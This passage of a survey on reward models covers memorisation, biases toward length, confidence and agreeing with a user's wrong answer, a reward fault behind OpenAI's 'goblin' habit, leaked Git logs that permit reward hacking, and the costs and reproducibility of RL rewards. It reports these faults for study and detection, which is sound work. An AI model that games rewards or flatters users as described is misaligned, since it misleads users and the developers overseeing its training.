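The comparisons also introduce faults. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied two datasets of human preferences, with about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. For each dataset they trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets, arranged so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability of the correct choice under the models trained on that pair, minus the average under the models trained without it. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

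They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted these scores. One was the margin, meaning how much better people had rated the winning response. The reward models memorised pairs with large margins, though it would be more sensible to learn general rules for these obvious cases and memorise the subtle or controversial ones. The Bradley-Terry loss could explain this, since widening the gap between the two rewards on an easy pair always lowers the loss a little. In the smaller dataset, the training objective used the margin directly, which may account for part of the result there, but the pattern also held in the other dataset, where the objective did not use the margin.

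The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how researchers had collected the data. The smaller dataset, PRISM, contains responses from 21 language models, and the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of language models that people tended to like, and they did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular model had written the better answer. In the larger dataset, memorisation was high for comparisons by people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which set them apart from the other participants. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or choice of topics.

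Finally, the reward models relied on simple cues, especially length and compliance with the request. They ranked unseen pairs well when people had preferred the longer or more complex response. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had seen it in training. Developers can easily miss this problem because the model appears to handle the exceptions in its own training data. Elsewhere it favors the longer response, and a policy in training soon produces responses that are not in that data.

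The reward models in the main experiment had only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced rerun with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The analysis finds associations, not causes. Each pair was missing from only five training runs, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy.

### Known biases in strong models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML, examines how far they have succeeded. It tests four recent reward models, most of them near the top of the current leaderboard, and an older one based on the DeBERTa network.

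The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. Padding should not affect how often the correct answer outscores the wrong one. The DeBERTa model scored the ordinary correct answer above the wrong one no more often than chance, but it usually scored the padded version above the wrong one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

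Other tests changed the wording or the context of an answer:

- Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong answer more often than not.
- Moving the correct answer to a different place in a list of options changed the results by 2 to 28%, depending on the model.
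- When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user in 24 to 63% of cases. This test included only questions that the model got right when the user made no suggestion.
- Scores correlated weakly with how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

Fein and colleagues also propose a correction that needs no retraining. They feed the reward model pairs of examples that differ only in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without the hedge, and record the network's internal activations just before it computes the score. Subtracting one average from the other, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction **p** that represents the feature. For any new response with activation **h**, they remove the part that lies along that direction:

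$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With α = 1, an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (1, 0) give (0, 4). The final layer then computes the score from **h**′.

The correction worked fairly well for length and hedging, and reduced the effect of position in three of the models. When reward models had to choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.076 to 0.007. The share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. After the length correction, average accuracy on a general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers call this no significant degradation, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

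The strength of the correction needs tuning for each model. In one experiment, the researchers measured whether a reward model favours statements of high confidence when the answer is right and low confidence when it is wrong. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The correction failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user, because the models represent deserved and undeserved agreement in much the same way, and removing one removed the other. The researchers expect sensitivity to style to be hard to correct this way too. They did not study how much policies learn these biases during training, so the benefit for a finished model is still unknown.

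### Faults that come to light after training

Developers can look for faults in a checking program by reading it before training starts. With a learned reward model, they have to guess what might be wrong, build examples that isolate the suspected fault, and run the model on them. Every test in *One Bias After Another* began with a bias that somebody had thought of. Exhaustive token scoring doesn't require such a guess, but it is practical only for answers of about one word.

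The findings also don't carry over well from one reward model to the next. Fein and colleagues found that both the size and the direction of a bias varied between models, and a correction that helped one could damage another. A developer who moves to a new base model or buys a new batch of comparisons therefore has to repeat much of the inspection. Opacity limits scaling mainly because developers can use more computing power to produce more reward models, but still have to inspect each one.

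The trained policy's behavior often reveals a fault in the reward model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case that began with GPT-5.1, which used the word "goblin" in ChatGPT 175% more than before. Staff noticed the increase after the model's launch in November 2025, but it did not look alarming, and the habit grew with later models. After GPT-5.4, the company found that users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". It then compared training outputs with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin", and found that a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

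The habit had by then spread to responses without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins in its coding product. The account doesn't specify whether the reward came from a model trained on comparisons or from a judge following instructions. Mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but a company with ample resources took several months and several model releases to trace a fault that anybody could spot by searching for one word, and a reward that slightly favours confident errors would be much harder to trace.

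### What benchmarks catch

Benchmarks are meant to spare developers some of this work. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would yield 25%. The best model in the original paper averaged 84.1%. One area consists of questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It penalises reward models whose scores differ more among the right answers than between right and wrong ones.

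Benchmark scores do carry information about reward models. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from other tests, and the quality of the picks correlated at 0.87 with the benchmark score. They also used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The reward models with low benchmark scores generally produced worse policies, so the benchmark does identify bad models. Christian and colleagues likewise found that reward models with similar ranks on the first RewardBench tended to order tokens similarly.

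Among decent reward models, benchmark scores were a much weaker guide to training results. Models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring models barely improved the policy because they came from a different line of models than the policy did. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that on the first RewardBench, higher scores among the top models were associated with worse results after training.

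Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model, instead of downloading the model itself. That is sensible, but it produces a new reward model that nobody has examined. Fein and colleagues point out a further risk, that a reward model built from the same family as the policy may favour that family's style and so overrate the policy.

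Setting the benchmark scores beside the bias tests for three reward models shows how much an average can leave out.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 score | Sides with a user's wrong answer | Sides with a user's right answer | Correlation of favoured confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 78.4 | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
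| Allen Institute for AI, on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 58% | nearly 100% | 0.27 |

The model with the highest benchmark score is the best at matching confidence to correctness, but it handles users' suggestions less well than the model in second place. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that a developer worried about flattery could choose the wrong model by relying on benchmark rank.

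Reward models with similar scores can behave differently in training, and the clearest case involves models that write out a judgment before giving a verdict. Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a model built for this purpose, with Qwen3-14B, a general language model used as a judge, and found that their scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They then used each to train the same policy under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding and instruction following, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

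The written judgments suggest that this happens because judges often pick the better reply for unsound reasons. In an example from the paper, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better reply is the kinder one, but a judge can pick it because it has a bulleted list. The benchmark counts that verdict as correct, but a policy trained on many such verdicts learns to write lists. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B, and the gap was similar or larger on the other two. When Lai and colleagues trained judges to match sound reasons as well as correct verdicts, policies trained with those judges improved.

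The evidence for the collapse is one comparison between two models. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both prepared the reference reasons and decided whether the judges' reasons agreed with them. A judge's written reason also may not be what produced its verdict. But a developer can check that reason before spending money on a training run, and a reward model that outputs only a score provides nothing comparable to check.

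## What a reward costs to build and to run

A developer pays for most of a reward before training begins, when people compare responses, experts write criteria, engineers build environments, and reviewers check all of it. During training, the developer also pays for the computing the grader uses on each rollout. AI developers publish few of these costs, so most of the prices below come from interviews, fundraising documents that reporters obtained, and companies that sell the work.

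### Comparisons

Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of *K* responses contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. About 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. For the chat models in its *Llama 2* paper (2023), Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, in weekly batches to keep up with the changing policy.

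The wages for a set of that size need not be very large. If a labeller makes 20 comparisons an hour and earns $21 an hour, 1.4 million comparisons cost about $1.5 million. The speed is a guess, but *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese profile of the data company Mercor, reports that some contractors received that wage on a 2025 project involving Meta's short videos.

Language models now make many of these comparisons. DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs for R1 required 264,000 judgments from an earlier model, so DeepSeek paid for computing time instead of labellers' wages. Meanwhile, developers have started to buy more expensive material from people. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that a record of how a real user behaved in an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and that a record of every step in a complete piece of work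 can sell for around 10,000 yuan ($1,500). People in the industry quoted these prices in late 2026, and buyers may end up paying less.

### Expert time

Criteria cost more than comparisons because the people who write them could be practising law or medicine instead. Mercor, which recruits such people for OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, advertised for experts in Chinese law at $70 to $80 an hour. It asked for an advanced law degree, at least two years of practice in China and 20 hours a week for about two months. Applicants had to pass two interviews with an AI system and a paid trial.

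HealthBench illustrates how much expert labour a large set of rubrics takes. For OpenAI, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 per physician and ten per conversation. OpenAI also had physicians assess whether responses met some of the criteria, to compare the model judge's verdicts with theirs.

Writing the criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations would cost $750,000 if each conversation took a physician two hours at $75 an hour. The hours and the rate are assumptions, and many physicians would want more than $75. The total is small next to the cost of training a leading model, but a policy using prompts at R1-Zero's rate would go through all 5,000 in 156 steps, or 1.5% of R1-Zero's training run.

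### Environments and tasks

The best public source on the price of environments is still the interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000, including its grader. In rare cases, an especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000. One interviewee estimated that a high-quality copy of a complicated product such as Slack costs around $300,000.

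A simple copy of a website for reinforcement learning costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The sellers hire overseas developers to imitate sites such as DoorDash. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, presumably for at least several million dollars in total, but it can reuse them for later models without paying again.

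An exclusive task or environment costs roughly four to five times as much as one the seller can also offer to competitors, according to two founders who independently gave Barber and Denain the same estimate. Contracts often run to seven figures per quarter, though one researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000.

Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. If other sellers do the same and their experts earn $75 an hour, a $200 task pays for less than two hours of expert work and a $2,000 task pays for about 18. Two hours is little time to write a realistic assignment, solve it, write a grader and have someone else check the result. For *APEX-SWE*, a software benchmark that Mercor built with the coding company Cognition, engineers preparing one fault-finding task had to write 500 to 1,000 lines of normal system logs and hide 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them.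 They also had to set up chat records, monitoring systems, the software environment and a reference fix.

Developers can get ordinary coding tasks without hiring an expert for each one. Kourabi and Patel describe how software for the SWE-rebench benchmark extracts them from public repositories. The software starts with 450,000 proposed code changes and keeps those that resolve a documented problem and come with tests. A language model then writes the installation instructions. The software keeps a task only if the original developers' change passes both kinds of test that SWE-bench requires. This leaves 21,336 tasks, less than 5% of the number of proposed changes.

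DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the prices from the interviews, that many tasks would cost between $5 million and $49 million. Automatic extraction avoids most of that expense, but the tasks inherit any gaps in the original developers' tests. The method also only works where people have already published both the work and a way to check it, and accountants and lawyers usually publish neither.

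### Quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them, which they did not consider especially difficult. One founder called maintaining quality while growing "the number one bottleneck that people see". A researcher at a newer AI company said that, day to day, this means keeping contractors motivated and making sure they don't pass off a language model's output as their own.

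On some Mercor projects, one person writes the task and another approves it, returns it for changes or discards it. Mercor also uses software that takes periodic screenshots to verify some contractors' hours. The buyer is therefore paying for a second expert and a layer of management, and may still need to do its own checks.

Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes what can happen when a buyer doesn't check. In its account, a 5-million-yuan order passes through several layers of subcontractors, and the people doing the work get 1.5 to 3 yuan (less than 50 cents) per item. They label the first 5% carefully and pad out the other 95%. The article is trade journalism and doesn't establish how common this is. Chinese AI developers have responded by training with and without each supplier's data, comparing the results and blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. This is a much better test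 than inspecting a sample, but it requires at least one extra training run.

Even a well-resourced developer can miss simple faults. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in their Git logs, which record past and later changes to the code. They say that Chinese developers assign too few people to such problems because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for an auditing service, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but their point about senior researchers seems plausible. The price of a task does not include the time these researchers spend on quality control.

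### Computing for the grader

Comparing a short mathematical answer with a reference costs almost nothing. A test suite needs its own copy of the software for every rollout, and large developers may run more than 10,000 copies at once. The cost of a judge depends mainly on how long the response is and how many times the judge processes it.

R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If a judge model had graded each one against ten criteria, reading 3,000 tokens per criterion at $1 per million tokens, it would have read about 160 billion tokens and cost about $160,000. Grading all ten criteria in one reading would cut the cost to roughly $16,000, and a smaller judge would cut it further, if training still works despite its mistakes.

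Agents are more expensive to judge because the transcript of one attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At the same assumed price, reading 500,000 tokens costs 50 cents, or $5 if the judge reads them separately for each of ten criteria.

Firms that build rewards also pay for computing. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference (running models) as on salaries. "Salaries" must mean pay for the company's own employees, because contractors receive two thirds of revenue, and three times that amount would be twice Mercor's revenue.

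### How much to spend on a task

Mechanize, a company that builds environments for AI developers, has argued that developers should pay much more for each task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) begin with the computing that a task uses in training. If an attempt takes *T* tokens at a price of *p* dollars per million, and the policy makes *G* attempts each time the developer uses the task, then *R* uses cost

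$$C = \frac{T \times p}{1{,}000{,}000} \times G \times R$$

They assume that each attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, or $7.50. With 64 attempts, each use of the task costs $480, and five uses over several research and production runs cost $2,400. They argue that a developer who spends that much on computing should not try to save money with a $100 task.

The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast. In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated that advanced training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected that average to grow fivefold within a year. At 100,000 tokens, the five uses cost $480 in total, so the essay advised against spending much less than about $500 per task at the time. Barber and Denain quote the $2,400 figure, which assumes 500,000 tokens, without saying that it was a projection.

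Because the formula only multiplies, an error in any one assumption changes the answer in proportion.

| Assumption changed | Cost per use | Cost over all uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per attempt | $96 | $480 |
| 2 million tokens per attempt | $1,920 | $9,600 |
| $5 per million tokens | $160 | $800 |
| 16 attempts | $120 | $600 |
| Two uses | $480 | $960 |
| 100,000 tokens, $5, 16 attempts and two uses | $8 | $16 |

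Some of these changes are easy to justify. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for Grok 4 output. Erdil and colleagues use it because computing used for training could have served paying customers instead. But that price includes a markup, and the reasoning holds only if xAI could have found more customers at the same price. The essay's group size of 64 is attributed to DeepSeek-R1's training, but DeepSeek's report gives 16 rollouts per question for R1-Zero.

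The number of uses is uncertain in both directions. In a later discussion among Mechanize staff, published as *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, Erdil says that a typical training run uses a task "maybe a couple of times", because a policy trained too often on the same tasks doesn't generalise well. Two uses in a single run would cost $960, and two uses in each of five runs would cost $4,800.

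According to one published reply, the essay is right about the direction but overstates what developers will spend on an average environment within a year, perhaps by ten times or more. The reply's estimate is $0.10 to $1 per long rollout and 100 to 1,000 rollouts per task, or $10 to $1,000 per task. Many training tasks are short, and customers' prices can easily be three times what the computing costs a developer. The reply acknowledges that the gap is smaller for the hardest software tasks, whose transcripts can run to millions of tokens, and that a few excellent environments may be worth the higher price.

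The reply also predicts that developers will spend about a tenth as much on environments as on reinforcement learning compute, because they can order more compute from an established industry but can't quickly find good ways to spend ten times as much on environments. A tenth of $2,400 is $240, near the bottom of the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave.

The essay's argument also has a gap. If tasks and computing are complements, a developer with more computing should be willing to pay more for a good task, but it doesn't follow that the developer should spend similar amounts on the two. That depends on how much another $1,000 would improve the task. It might greatly improve a simulated hospital records system but would hardly improve an arithmetic problem with a correct answer.

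The essay predicted that developers would soon favour quality over quantity and pay a few thousand dollars per task. Prices from January 2026 were mostly lower than that, though the prediction still had seven months to run. The later discussion, from the same company, fits poorly with the prediction. In it, Niederman and colleagues say that developers want very large quantities of cheaper tasks for training and pay more per task for evaluations, which researchers run repeatedly to compare versions of a model.

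### A set of 1,000 tasks

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 office tasks, spread over copies of five applications. In the cheap case, each task costs $200 and each application copy costs $20,000. In the expensive case, each task costs $2,000 and each copy costs $300,000. The developer uses every task five times, with 64 attempts each time.

For computing costs, the cheap case assumes that each attempt uses 100,000 tokens at $5 per million and that a judge reads each transcript once. The expensive case uses Mechanize's token count and price, and assumes that the judge reads each transcript ten times. The judge costs $1 per million tokens in both cases.

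| Cost of 1,000 tasks | Cheap case | Expensive case |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and graders | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Five application copies | $100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Computing for the attempts | $160,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Computing for the judge | $32,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Total | $492,000 | $7,500,000 |

Buying the tasks and applications takes roughly half the money in either case. The interviewees did not specify whether their prices were for exclusive sales. If the prices were for non-exclusive sales, exclusive rights would raise the cost of these purchases to at least $1.2 million in the cheap case and as much as $17.5 million in the expensive one. If reviewers reject a third of the tasks delivered and the seller doesn't replace them, each usable task costs 50% more.

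Mechanize's warning applies most clearly to a mixture of the two cases, in which a developer buys $300,000 worth of cheap tasks and applications and then spends $4 million on computing to train with them. It would make sense for that developer to pay for better graders, or at least to pay someone to check its existing ones.

### Spending on environments and on computing

Environments take a much smaller share of a whole company's spending. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. They compare this with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The first figure is about 5% of the second, although the two belong to different companies.

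*RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments under contracts signed in 2025, and projects that this will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. On those numbers, actual spending in 2026 could be well below the $1 billion discussed.

Newer totals suggest a similarly small share. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, and 91% of it, about $560 million, came from companies that develop large AI models, as 周 reports from fundraising documents that The Information obtained. In the same six months, Anthropic alone spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if Anthropic had paid Mercor the whole $560 million,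 that would have been equal to about 6% of its computing and infrastructure spending. The percentage is only a rough guide, because Anthropic buys from many other suppliers and Mercor sells evaluations and demonstrations as well as rewards.

The computing totals have since grown. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter. Epoch AI's *frontier labs dont use most ai compute* cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. Both totals include serving customers, so neither shows what reinforcement learning costs. This is much of the reason environments look cheap beside these totals but expensive in the example of 1,000 tasks.

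Spending in China is harder to break down. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, with no separate figure for environments. Forbes got the estimate from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

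Even if rewards take only 5% of a budget, they can hold up the work funded by the other 95% when nobody can make enough good ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more. According to the reply to Mechanize, spending on environments is also hard to increase quickly. That difficulty lowers the estimate of what developers will spend, but it supports the idea that rewards are a bottleneck.

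Sellers have an interest in that idea. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody (2026), wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced the company's latest funding, that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models become more capable. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Scarce supply could explain the increase, but so could a change in what the company sells.

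Better evidence would compare what an extra dollar achieves when spent on tasks with what it achieves when spent on computing. Mercor has published results only for tasks. It had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks and used them to train a large Qwen model further, and the model's success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the prices in the interviews, the 1,928 training tasks would cost between $390,000 and $3.9 million. Completing the comparison would require a run that spends the same money on more computing and keeps the tasks the developer already had.

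## Why results with a given reward are hard to reproduce

Results with a given reward often can't be reproduced. The developer may never have published the reward, or the judge may have been a commercial model that has since changed. Two runs with identical settings can end several points apart. In the most confusing cases, researchers credit the reward with a gain that came from the base model. These problems also make it hard to compare spending on tasks with spending on computing, since the comparison would take at least two training runs and would mean little if either came out differently when repeated.

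### What developers publish

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 described the parts of the model's reward, the number of comparisons used to train its helpfulness model, and the stage of training at which it used learned rewards. Not all of the company's later reports have been as informative. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out that the paper accompanying the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4 devotes only two paragraphs of its more than 50 pages to training data. For a coding agent, that data includes most of the reward, because each task comes with the tests that score it. Researchers outside the company can download DeepSeek-V4 and measure what it does, but they cannot repeat its training.

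Closed developers don't release their weights or tasks, and they may publish details about a reward only after something has gone wrong. For example, OpenAI disclosed the faulty "Nerdy" reward in its account of its models' goblin habit, but not what kind of verifier produced the scores. Another team can learn from this account but can't test whether the same reward would cause the same habit in a different model.

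Raoof and colleagues released their own project, OpenThoughts-Agent, in full, including the training sets, the software that builds them, the experimental data and the trained models. Their best reinforcement learning tasks are programming-contest problems rewritten as single Python functions, with automatically generated tests. Another team can check those tests for flaws and train a different policy on the same reward. All the tasks run in one software environment, and none depends on a GitHub repository that might change or disappear.

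Repeating the work still takes a lot of computing. Their main reinforcement learning run, for a model of only 8 billion parameters, used 24 A100 processors for about 46 hours, or about 1,100 processor-hours. Comparing two rewards with three such runs each would take about 6,600 processor-hours.

### Judges that change

A team can publish its full rubric but leave out the judge, the model that scores responses using the rubric. *Judging the Judges* found that changing the judge changes the trained policy. If the judge is a commercial model, the company that runs it can update or retire it, possibly in the middle of a training run.

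How much an update to the judge matters depends on how it changes the score differences within a group of rollouts. Suppose a judge scores four rollouts 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If a new version of the judge takes 0.1 off every score, the advantages stay the same. If it instead takes 0.4 off only the first rollout because it penalizes long answers, the scores become 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1. Training then discourages the first rollout, which it previously encouraged most, even though the rubric hasn't changed.

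Some teams avoid the problem by keeping commercial models out of the reward. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to carry out machine-learning tasks, such as improving a program that makes predictions from a table of data. A test script checks whether the policy has improved on the starting program by enough. An additional reward for each tool call, called SPICE, comes from a frozen copy of the policy.

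A commercial model still shaped the policy before reinforcement learning began. Gemini 3.6 Flash generated 8,000 demonstrations, before filtering, for each version of the preliminary fine-tuning. The paper identifies Gemini by its API name, which doesn't specify the exact weights. For the Qwen models, it gives the repositories where anyone can download the weights. If Google retires that version of Gemini, other teams won't be able to generate new demonstrations the same way.

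Using an open model to generate demonstrations does not necessarily worsen results. Raoof and colleagues compared five models as sources of demonstrations. Policies fine-tuned on demonstrations from GLM-4.7, whose weights are public, averaged 18.2% on three agent benchmarks. Those fine-tuned on demonstrations from GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 11.9%, although GPT-5.3-Codex was itself the strongest of the five models on those benchmarks.

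### Two runs with the same reward

Two runs with the same reward and settings produce different rollouts from the first step because the training software picks tokens at random. An early success makes similar rollouts more likely, so a small difference between the runs can grow.

For OpenThoughts-Agent, Raoof and colleagues report a variation of 2.0 points between repeated runs. They compare this with an experiment in which they trained the same policy on eight task sources, with identical settings and a reward of 1 or 0 from each source's own verifier. Before this training, the policy averaged 15.1% on the three benchmarks.

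| Source of tasks | Average score after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Contest problems as Python functions | 21.7% | +6.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 17.4% | +2.3 |
| Nemotron code tasks | 16.2% | +1.1 |
| InferredBugs | 15.6% | +0.5 |
| Freelance tasks | 15.3% | +0.2 |
| SWE-smith | 15.1% | 0.0 |
| Code contests | 15.1% | 0.0 |
| Bash commands | 14.1% | −1.0 |

The gains or losses from the bottom six sources are all smaller than 2.0 points, so repeating any of those runs could turn a gain into a loss or the reverse. The 1.1-point improvement in the Nemotron run could therefore be noise, yet a paper that reported only that run could have presented it as a real gain.

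Raoof and colleagues conclude that the source matters, because the best and worst sources are 7.6 points apart. They are probably right, but comparing that gap with the 2.0 points between two repeats makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The largest gap among eight runs will usually be wider than the gap between two. If two repeats typically differ by 2.0 points, and scores follow a normal distribution, eight repeats of one run would span about 5 points on average. The contest problems do stand out, scoring 4.3 points above the next source, but that run would be worth repeating before building on the result.

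More runs make smaller differences visible. If runs with the same reward have a standard deviation of *s*, and a team averages *n* runs for each of two rewards, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

$$\text{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With *s* = 2 points, the standard error is 2.8 points for single runs and 1.6 for three runs each. Researchers usually want a difference of about twice the standard error before they rule out chance. The difference must therefore exceed about 5.7 points with single runs, or about 3.3 with three runs each.

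Yu and colleagues ran their larger model three times with each of two rewards. On 25 tasks similar to those in training, policies trained with SPICE succeeded 68.7% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for policies rewarded only for the final outcome. On ten tasks with unfamiliar data or prediction targets, the averages were 48.0% and 43.0%.

The 20.8-point difference on familiar tasks is far too large to be noise, but the 5-point difference on unfamiliar tasks is less certain. Each policy made 100 attempts at the unfamiliar tasks, so three runs give 300 attempts per reward. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points from the evaluation alone. For the smaller model, SPICE beat an earlier kind of step-by-step reward by 1 point on the unfamiliar tasks, or one extra success in 100 attempts. All three runs also began from the same fine-tuned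 checkpoint, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the fine-tuning.

### Random rewards that worked

Repeating a run many times establishes that a gain is real, but not that the reward caused it. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards ranging from correct to meaningless. They used GRPO and kept the prompts and other settings the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

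| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model gave most often | +24.1 |
| Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

A researcher who had tried only one of these rewards, even the coin toss, could have published it as a successful method. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, the correct reward did clearly better than the meaningless ones, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

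Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models. Rewarding wrong answers also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but rewarding wrong answers or rewarding at random nearly always failed to improve Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers also tested two published methods on these models, one that rewards agreement with the majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both consistently improved Qwen models but rarely helped the other families.

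Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math already tended to use Python code in its reasoning. It wrote code in 65% of its answers on MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python, without any training, raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

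The habit of writing Python doesn't explain all of the gains. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only answers without Python, the reward for boxed answers stopped helping, but the reward for wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500.

It also doesn't explain how random rewards could strengthen any habit. Random advantages average to zero, so they shouldn't push the policy in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, which under random rewards tends to push a token's probability back up once it has fallen by more than a set amount, usually 20%, and back down once it has risen by more than that. A probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because it would exceed 1. Only the upward push can apply to such a token, so the policy becomes more likely to do what it already usually does. When the researchers removed clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably, and performance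 rose or fell by chance depending on the random seed. The 2025 version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but Shao and colleagues give clipping as the explanation in the abstract revised in February 2026.

### Memory or skill

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, the rate was zero for both models. In their account, clipping does favour likely tokens, but in Qwen this brings out memorized answers.

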